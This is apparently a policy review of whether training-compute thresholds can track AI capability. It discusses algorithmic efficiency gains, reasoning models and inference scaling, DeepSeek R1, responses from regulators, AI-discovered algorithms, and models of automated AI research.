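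Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold. When the team compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the actual gain was 7.9-fold. They explain the shortfall by noting that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time makes each part look more important than it was.

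The team used other people's results for changes that are hard to test in such small models. They allowed a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each word, a threefold gain for better data, and a 1.6-fold gain for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of nearly 300.

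The missing gain might appear only in larger models, so the team trained Transformers and LSTMs at sizes from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The scaling-law exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the Transformer's exponent is 1.4 times the LSTM's, its compute-equivalent gain grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

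The measured gain was 7.9-fold at an easy error target and 29-fold at a harder one, which needs more compute. The fitted lines imply a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. These figures come from the paper's latest version and differ slightly from those Forethought took from an earlier one. The team also built a "retro" Transformer without several of the improvements made after 2017. Its line was almost parallel to the modern one, so those improvements helped by about the same factor at every size.

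The other change that seems to depend on scale is the Chinchilla recipe. The team calculated its gain from published scaling laws instead of training models, and got only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This assumes that developers followed the old recipe before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

The reconstruction then goes up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team takes as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes 352-fold, Chinchilla 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a log scale, where the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total and the Transformer alone for 72%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but it works out to 2.1-fold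 a year, reasonably close to the estimate from past models.

### Why there may be no single rate

If most of the gain came from two changes, a smooth trend in efficiency can continue for years without new inventions. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and only enlarged it afterwards. Its lead over the LSTM would keep growing, and a study that used the LSTM as its reference would record progress every year. In a similar example from the MIT team, a series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year against the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so its rate of improvement by that measure is zero.

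A developer whose budget stays fixed therefore gets much less from better algorithms than one whose budget grows. At 10^16 FLOP, the reconstruction gives a gain of perhaps 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold gain expected from ten years of Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement. Forethought concludes that a cap on training compute would weaken more slowly than the usual figure of threefold a year implies, and that there is less reason to pair the cap with restrictions on algorithm research.

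That conclusion assumes that researchers under a cap would keep finding the same sort of improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If growth stopped, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well with little compute, and regulators could learn little from past progress about how much those methods might achieve.

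### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest experimental runs used around 10^17 FLOP, so the reconstruction extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes become very large errors over that distance. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, holding the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Another way of making the same change gave a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

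The share due to the two scale-dependent changes is more robust, since it stays above half in all of these cases. The first part of the extrapolation also has some outside support. The MIT team set out to test a hypothesis about the switch to the Transformer from *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which puts the gain at 20- to 50-fold at about 10^19 FLOP. That is somewhat lower than the MIT lines suggest, but much higher than the gain in the smallest tests.

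The LSTM's scaling exponent is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. With better settings, LSTMs might scale better, and the gap between the two would shrink. The MIT team mentions a precedent in SGD, a simple optimizer that people long considered much worse than the alternatives for training Transformers, until someone found settings that made it nearly as good.

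The team may also have erred in the other direction by treating mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grew with scale. If these studies are right, mixture-of-experts designs are a third, more recent scale-dependent change.

### Better data and distillation

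A method whose benefits grow with scale helps a developer who keeps spending more, but it doesn't explain very well how a later Transformer matches an earlier one with a tenth of the compute. Ho notes that capabilities also rose over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he finds it hard to believe that better algorithms alone were responsible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar.

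Better training data is the obvious candidate. Ho considers Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) the best version of the argument. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that studies of released models can't separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms are again contributing more than they did from 2022 to 2024, including new attention designs and a new optimizer called Muon.

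The most direct test is Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel and Han published in September 2026. They trained models on combinations of seven public model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. At the top budget, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, and replacing the model recipe improved it 3.7-fold. Making both changes improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That is less than the 44-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains, so the improvements overlap, much as the components did in the MIT experiments.

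Both experiments give annual rates well below Ho's best guess. They leave out the later stages of training, and Patel and Han's models were too small to benefit fully from changes that matter at scale. Some of the gains from better data may also shrink in bigger training runs, because a small model has limited capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from nearly everything. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a study of models that match images with text, found that keeping only the best 10 to 20% of the data worked best on a small compute budget. With more compute, the benefit faded because training had to repeat the same examples. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

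Byrnes uses a single case as a rough check on whether his account is plausible. In early 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later a program called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. He guesses that eightfold of that came from better data, sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software tuned for the chips. He thinks core algorithms after the Transformer have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

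Distillation can reduce training compute by much more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Part of the reduction arises because people normally don't count the compute used to produce the larger model. For a threshold, it matters more that a distilled model can't exist before the model it was distilled from. If distillation accounts for most catch-up, a dangerous capability will usually appear first in a large model that the rules cover, and copies that take much less compute will follow quickly. MIRI's figure of 16- to 60-fold a year would then be a good guide to how soon the copies will arrive, but of little use for estimating the chance that such a capability will first appear in a model trained with little compute.

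### Why early tests can miss a large gain

Anyone trying to spot the next Transformer will probably have to judge it from small experiments, which can be misleading. In the MIT results, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach the easy error target, and part of that advantage came from improvements that did not yet exist in 2017. If the fitted lines are extended to lower compute, they cross near 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better design. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale. A major advance could therefore look like a modest improvement, or even a step backwards, in the paper that introduces it.

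The rise from 7.9-fold to 29-fold occurred within the range of the experiments, over a less than hundredfold increase in the Transformer's compute, so this lesson doesn't depend on the long extrapolation. It does depend on the LSTM having been tested fairly. Because the evidence comes mainly from one architecture change, it shows that early tests can miss a large gain, but not how often they do.

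*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports an architecture that is about 1.34 times as efficient as a plain Transformer near 10^20 FLOP. A constant gain of that size would hardly matter to a regulator, but one that grew as fast as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM would exceed 250-fold at 10^26 FLOP. The 1.34 figure is consistent with both possibilities. Repeating the measurement at 10^21 FLOP would distinguish them, because the gain would still be 1.3-fold if it were constant and more than threefold if it were growing that fast. The trend across several compute scales is therefore much more informative than the best score at one scale.

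Some developers already test whether efficiency gains hold as training runs get larger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder", a series of progressively larger training runs. The developer tries every proposed change to the pre-training recipe on the ladder and calculates how much compute the old recipe would need for the same result. It accepts a change only if efficiency improves reliably across the runs. That rule suits a company that wants dependable gains, but if applied strictly, it could reject a method that does badly in the smaller runs and improves efficiency only in the largest ones.

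Small-scale tests also produce false alarms. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Heavy data filtering may be one such idea. An observer who reacted to every large gain in a small model would spend a lot of time on methods whose benefits fade at larger scale.

Larger experiments reduce both errors, because a gain that grows with scale eventually becomes too large to miss. In Forethought's hypothetical in which nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one trained with today's compute might outperform an LSTM a hundredfold. The developers with the most compute are therefore in the best position to recognise such a method, while outside researchers with small budgets may have only the early, ambiguous results.

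## Two observed shifts: reasoning models and DeepSeek

Two events have already tested the assumptions behind compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This mainly weakened assumption 3, that training matters more than inference. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed about as well as o1 and reportedly cost far less to train. Its release mainly weakened assumption 4, that few actors can reach the frontier.

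### How reasoning models gain capability

An ordinary language model starts writing its answer immediately, and it does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token whether the question is easy or hard. A reasoning model first writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text it works from, so the model can split a problem into parts, catch a mistake and try another approach. A longer chain uses more inference compute and, up to a point, gives better answers.

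Models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. The developer takes a model that has finished pre-training and gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. The model makes many attempts, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This training does not require a larger base model or a large new collection of text. OpenAI's announcement of o1 reported that the model's scores on a difficult mathematics competition rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for answering.

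Ruiloba Portilla reports that reasoning models achieved a tenfold compute-equivalent gain on three tests of mathematics and science. With that gain, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the thresholds in California and New York, would match an ordinary model's scores on these tests if the ordinary model were trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) attributes the previous year's advances mainly to these techniques and not to larger models. Models from early 2024 could answer less than 5% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and by August 2025 the best could answer about 26%. But developers also kept building larger models. The four largest training runs known at the time all produced models published in 2025, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came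 from the techniques and how much from larger models.

### Inference at deployment

The consequences for regulation depend on where developers spend the extra inference compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, when the model answers users, from inference during training, when the developer uses the model's long reasoning to help produce a better one.

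For inference at deployment, he offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the usual compute on each answer. Four extra orders of magnitude of inference compute improve performance as much as 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model performs as if it had been trained with almost 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model well above California's. Someone could also run the model normally most of the time and use 100,000 times as much compute on a few important tasks.

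Ord recognised that many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference. He thought developers were quickly raising that limit, and noted that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute on a test of abstract reasoning as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

While a fellow at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla found almost the same exchange rate. In his data, 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute match one order more training compute, so an order of magnitude of inference is worth about 0.7 of training. The gains from inference, however, flattened out in every half-year release period he examined. His data therefore support a gain of about one order of magnitude for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, but not the almost three in Ord's example.

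He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. On a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from extra inference as the smaller model. The smaller model gained more on a test of using software tools. Ruiloba Portilla suspects that larger models benefit most from extra inference on hard, long tasks. If so, training compute limits performance most on the tasks that worry regulators, although one pair of models is not much evidence.

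The data don't rule out a worse outcome. The number of tokens a model can use before its score peaks has generally grown, and there are too few public results to tell whether the exchange rate is changing. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a user runs the same problem many times and keeps the best result. An attacker who can check whether code works might well use this method.

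Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is right if it means that officials can't predict how a model will perform from training compute alone. But Ruiloba Portilla still considers thresholds useful because of the ceiling that training compute sets, as long as regulators allow for a jump in capability after release.

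Ord also expected heavy inference at deployment to reduce some dangers. Once a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run perhaps millions of copies. If each copy needs a hundred times as much inference, the company can run only a hundredth as many, so a new capability would affect the world more slowly. Stolen or openly published parameters would also be less useful, because whoever had them would still have to pay for the inference. But inference is much easier than training to spread over many sites, which weakens assumption 2, that dangerous work needs large, visible clusters.

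A legislature could count inference compute toward the threshold, but whether a model crossed it would then depend on how each customer used the model, and officials could no longer classify the model before its release. As a compromise, Ord suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP and any model above about 10^24 FLOP trained to benefit from long inference. Developers could still tell in advance whether the rule covered them, though they might argue over what counts as such training.

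### Inference during training

In the simplest version, a reasoning model works on a problem for a long time, a program checks the answer, and the developer adds the successful solutions to the next model's training data. Ord thinks this could help developers who have run short of good text. On its own, it would mostly let them resume scaling up pre-training.

Iterated distillation and amplification could bring much faster progress. The developer trains a new model to give the same answers as the old one without the long reasoning, then lets the new model reason at length and trains a third model on its even better answers.

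DeepMind used a cycle of this kind for AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 program for the board game Go. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure used it thousands of times to look further ahead. The search played better than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, then repeated the process. Within three days the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the network played at roughly the level of a human professional without search.

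Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but most work people want from a language model has neither. Ord says it is not at all clear that the cycle would work for language models, and that it might stall after a few rounds.

The evidence that companies are using this cycle of generating reasoning and training on it is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla finds that new models have halved in size about every 15 months relative to what the Chinchilla recipe recommends for the same training budget, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. Both trends make it cheaper to generate large amounts of reasoning for training, but they would also exist if companies only wanted to serve customers cheaply. They therefore show that the cycle has become affordable, but not that anyone has completed it.

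A rule that counts all training compute would, in principle, include this work, but the improvement happens inside the company, which makes it difficult for governments to deal with. Ord warns that a developer could go through several rounds before releasing anything, leaving the public and policymakers to face a sudden jump. MIRI's proposed treaty directly addresses this stage by prohibiting post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit in its general prohibition.

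### Who expected reasoning models

The idea had been public for years. Besides AlphaGo Zero, two other proposals for the same cycle appeared in 2017, one from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2021 Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in board games. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that developers could cut training compute by about one order of magnitude by increasing inference compute by one or two. A regulator who had read this work would have known that assumption 3 could fail, but not when someone would make the method work well for general-purpose language models.

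Many experts underestimated how quickly reasoning models would improve. The first *International AI Safety Report* was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI published early results for o3, three months after publishing the o1 charts. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio (2025), had to add a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had "thought was out of reach until recently".

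Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, examined what the change meant for lawmakers. He found that nearly every major rule for frontier AI, in force or in draft, assumed that developers would make progress by scaling up pre-training. Reliance on pre-training had let regulators roughly predict a model's ability from the data and compute used to train it, and concentrate on the few companies able to afford the largest runs.

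Caputo feared that both advantages would disappear if pre-training reached a ceiling, which he called the pretraining frontier. The leading companies would stop needing ever more chips for training, chips would become cheaper, and many newcomers would reach the same ceiling. They would then compete through new methods that are harder to predict. But he also considered that inference could become the scarce resource and keep the largest companies ahead.

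The ceiling has not appeared so far. Caputo and Ord both relied on reports from late 2024 that the leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, but Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, the same month Ord's essay came out. The broader criticism of the rules doesn't depend on a ceiling, because if capability comes from several sources, a law that measures only one will miss some models even while that source keeps growing.

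### What DeepSeek's model took to train

DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 for about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using 14.8 trillion tokens. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token.

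A standard approximation multiplies the parameters in use by the number of training tokens and by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10^24 using its own formulas. Either figure is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The further training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use about twice as much compute as V3 itself for the total to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. R1 was therefore very probably below every threshold now in force, although V3 alone used more compute than MIRI's proposed treaty would allow.

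The cost attracted more attention than the compute. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. The company said this left out earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries, since it counts only chip rental, and the reinforcement learning for R1, since it covers only V3.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model of similar cost, objects to such figures in general. Its main 32-billion-parameter model would have cost $2.75 million at the same hourly price, but the paper prefers to report how many days the work took. Some of that time went to trying different settings, testing intermediate versions and dealing with an unstable cluster. Even this account mostly describes using a finished recipe, not the research that produced it.

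The cost of the whole research programme reflects what it takes to be the first to develop such a model. Because DeepSeek published its methods, the cost of the final run is a better guide to what a competent follower would have to spend. Assumption 4 is partly about followers, so the smaller figure is less misleading for a regulator than it first seems.

### A shock to policymakers, but near the trend

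Langan Riekhof and Lin explain why R1 shocked policymakers in Washington but not most AI researchers. Officials had believed that China couldn't produce competitive AI at scale. Academic publications, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened, but officials did not talk often enough with the people following it.

The two authors also blame a failure of imagination. American export controls had reduced China's access to the best chips, and observers assumed this would hold its developers back. DeepSeek's engineers instead wrote software that made better use of the chips they had. Programmers had known how to do this for decades, but had fallen out of the habit while each new generation of chips was much faster than the last.

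Investors were surprised too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a news report of a sell-off in AI shares and a record loss in Nvidia's market value. DeepSeek had published the chip-hours and the $5.6 million figure with V3, about a month before it released R1.

Another view is that DeepSeek's model followed an existing trend. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* partly supports this. Its formulas predict that training a model of V3's design would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. This makes DeepSeek's figure plausible, and the author concludes that the design still followed earlier scaling laws. But the formulas estimate only the computation needed for training, so they can't show that the model's performance was on trend.

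GPT-4 allows a rough check on performance. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, estimates that it cost $50 million to $100 million to train. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3. A fall from that range to V3's $5.6 million is a 3.5- to 5-fold drop per year, including the effect of cheaper hardware, which is well within the measured rates of progress. The comparison overstates the drop if the GPT-4 estimates include costs that DeepSeek left out. It also doesn't show whether R1 was unusually cheap for a reasoning model, because OpenAI has not published what o1 cost.

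The two accounts are compatible. Someone who extended the cost trend in 2023 could have predicted that a developer would train a model of GPT-4's quality for several million dollars by the end of 2024. They could not have predicted from the trend which developer would do it, and policymakers had assumed that it wouldn't be a Chinese one. As a test of compute thresholds, DeepSeek is therefore closer to steady improvement than to a paradigm shift. That is only partly reassuring, because even a predictable improvement produced a highly capable model that the thresholds did not cover.

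The rapid spread of reasoning models is harder to reconcile with the rules. DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, and released R1 under a licence that let anyone use and modify it. That was less time than California allows between its yearly reviews. Distillation can spread reasoning ability further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading ones.

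### Later Chinese models and export controls

DeepSeek is one of several Chinese companies that have released open models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its parameters on 27 July, according to a source in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). In the research papers covered by *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Chinese models account for 60.5% of uses of open models, and Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounts for nearly half. OpenAI's open model appears in 0.7% of the papers.

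*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are about three months behind the best models on average. If a dangerous capability followed that pattern, officials would have about three months between its appearance in a frontier model and its release to everyone. These figures weaken assumption 4 more than assumption 1, because we can't tell from popularity or a short lag how much compute the later models needed. Some of them may have exceeded the EU's threshold.

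The implications for export controls are less clear. Writing in May 2026, Langan Riekhof and Lin treat the controls as one reason Chinese engineers developed more efficient software. On that view, restricting compute speeds up the algorithmic progress that later weakens the restriction. But nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. It trained an impressive model with 2,048 and might have trained a better one with 20,000. The controls did not keep China away from the frontier, but they may still have had an effect.

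Caputo expected the controls to become useless if developers came to depend mainly on new algorithms or better data. Reasoning models may instead give chips a second use as a point of control, because serving long answers to millions of users takes a lot of inference compute. A 2026 news report, cited in the study of financial markets, described Moonshot pausing Kimi subscriptions "amid hot demand". The pause would be consistent with a shortage of chips for inference, though Moonshot may have had other reasons.

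### How official bodies responded

The scientific advisers responded first, and legislators mostly kept the numbers they had.

| Date | Response | Months after o1 | Months after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Chair's note in the *International AI Safety Report* discusses o3 and R1 | 4 | 0 |
| July 2025 | EU guidelines explain which inference counts as training compute | 10 | 6 |
| September 2025 | California's law counts reinforcement learning but keeps 10^26 | 12 | 8 |
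| October 2025 | First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* | 13 | 9 |
| July 2026 | EU threshold still at 10^25 | 22 | 18 |

In a January note, Bengio called inference scaling a possible way past earlier limits and mentioned R1 as evidence that researchers were already reducing its cost. He also told readers to treat the report's risk assessments as out of date, since AI had gained capabilities after it was written. The team then began publishing shorter updates between the yearly editions. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they explained that an annual report could not keep up, and that reasoning models had been a recent development with uncertain implications when the first edition appeared.

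The EU's response was more technical. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they train on private synthetic data, they must include the compute used to generate it, even for samples they discard. A company that generates 100 solutions and keeps the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning would seem to cover a model's failed attempts during reinforcement learning. The guidelines therefore cover much of what Ord calls inference during training.

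They also leave several gaps:

- Developers needn't count the compute that went into synthetic data anyone can access. A company could fine-tune a model on published reasoning from R1 and count only its own training.
- The training of a parent model doesn't count when a developer distils it into another. If the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the new model took 3 × 10^24, including the private data generated for it, the new model would be below the EU's threshold.
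- Someone who modifies an existing model normally becomes its legal provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For a model like V3, that allows about 10^24 FLOP of further reinforcement learning.

The Commission could cover a model like R1 by using its power to designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But someone has to recognise the capability first, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

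Compute used for inference at deployment is still not counted, and Ansari finds that the UK's emerging code of practice ignores it too. He assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run models, and concludes that fifteen already have technical foundations in commercial use. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and controls at a cloud provider don't affect an open model run on someone's own chips.

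## Breakthroughs made by AI systems or kept inside companies

Outsiders had some public warning of reasoning models and DeepSeek's methods. Researchers had discussed inference scaling for years before o1, and DeepSeek published its chip-hours a month before it released R1. Outsiders get less warning when an AI system produces a finished algorithm without the usual partial results, or when a company keeps a discovery to itself. Both happened in late 2026, in mathematics and cryptography.

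### The 9/4 proof

Most of the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. The ordinary method takes about n^3 multiplications for two n-by-n grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n^2 entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

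In early October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company credited the method to an unnamed internal model. Several mathematicians soon re-proved the result, and before the end of the month a computer scientist had explained it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026). On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The proof works by contradiction. An algorithm with a smaller exponent could be used to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different, until it fell below a known minimum.

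The matrix multiplication exponent fell by 0.44 in the 55 years after Strassen's paper, then by another 0.12 in one autumn. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote of the change that old questions were now simply getting answered, "rather than slowly illuminated with a drip-drip-drip of clues". Forecasters normally use such clues to tell that a result is close.

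OpenAI had released the 9/4 method on 6 October as one of 372 results. The next day, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Its file name is dated 23 September, so OpenAI apparently held it for about two weeks. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. An important algorithm could therefore be public for some time before anyone outside the company knew what it could be used for.

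This kind of discovery can also be cheap. OpenAI reported in the summer that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the company had not said how many attempts at that price failed.

### Why a better exponent need not make training cheaper

Maier expects no change to practical computing from the 9/4 result. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as the matrices become arbitrarily large. That number is c · n^2.25, where c is a constant that the exponent does not determine. A plausible size for a matrix in a large language model is n = 16,384. At that size, dividing the ordinary method's n^3 by n^2.25 gives n^0.75, or about 1,450, so the new method is slower if its constant is more than about 1,450 times the ordinary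 method's. Methods designed to lower the exponent often have enormous constants.

Hardware is another obstacle, because AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method of multiplying matrices and spend much of their time moving numbers in and out of memory. Strassen's method has a small constant and would in theory cut the multiplications at this size about 6.5-fold. But AI developers still generally use the ordinary method, because Strassen's needs extra additions and memory traffic and is less accurate.

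The lower bound may be more informative to a regulator than the method. OpenAI's paper gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every matrix size, so at n = 16,384 no exact method can reduce the number by more than a factor of about 2,900. If all the arithmetic in training fell by that factor, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 3 × 10^22. That would still be a large reduction, but the bound does limit how much faster exact matrix multiplication could undermine a compute threshold. It doesn't apply to approximate methods or to new designs that multiply fewer matrices.

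AI systems have made much smaller improvements to software that companies use. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. The company says it made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The company also says it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It made code for FlashAttention, a fast way to run a standard part of the Transformer, up to 32.5% faster, according to the same account.

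Making training ten times cheaper would take about 230 separate savings of 1%. A faster routine also does the same arithmetic in less time, so the FLOP count stays the same. Such improvements make large runs more affordable, which weakens assumption 4 (that few actors can reach the frontier), but they do not bring any model below a threshold.

### The feedback model of AI research

Small gains would matter more if each one helped AI systems find the next. The usual model of this feedback assumes that the efficiency of AI software, S, grows in proportion to R^r, where R is the total research effort so far and r, the returns parameter, is the model's main parameter. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient.

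Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets a company run more researchers, or better ones, so the effort added each month rises in proportion to S:

dR/dt = k · R^r

Here k is a constant, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take the following times.

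| Returns parameter r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. At r = 2, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall tenfold in 14 months and tenfold again in the next four and a half. A regulator who planned reviews around the first fall would be too late for the second. (Taken literally, the model then predicts infinite efficiency within two years, so it must break down at some point.)

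In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports estimates of r both above and below 1. r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so any error in measuring software progress also affects r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study this feedback, object that the existing estimates assume only threefold progress a year. If progress were tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, r would be about 2.1 times larger, and an estimate of 0.6 would become 1.26.

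Scale-dependent improvements bring the estimate back down. The Transformer's advantage grew as developers used more compute, so part of the past gain in efficiency came from buying chips. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat that part of the gain. If it made up half of past progress on a log scale, the 1.26 would fall to 0.63. Ho thinks the net effect of the two corrections is unclear. He considers the evidence for the compute bottleneck shaky and thinks automated researchers might find ways around it.

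### Cheap to invent, expensive to confirm

The bottleneck would be tighter if the most important improvements appeared only in large experiments. Josephson (2025) describes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* how he, Jack Sanderson and colleagues sorted past advances for *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They called an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at small scale, and compute-independent otherwise.

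The team tested several advances on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent ones (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training, although developers later used it in much larger models such as Google's PaLM.

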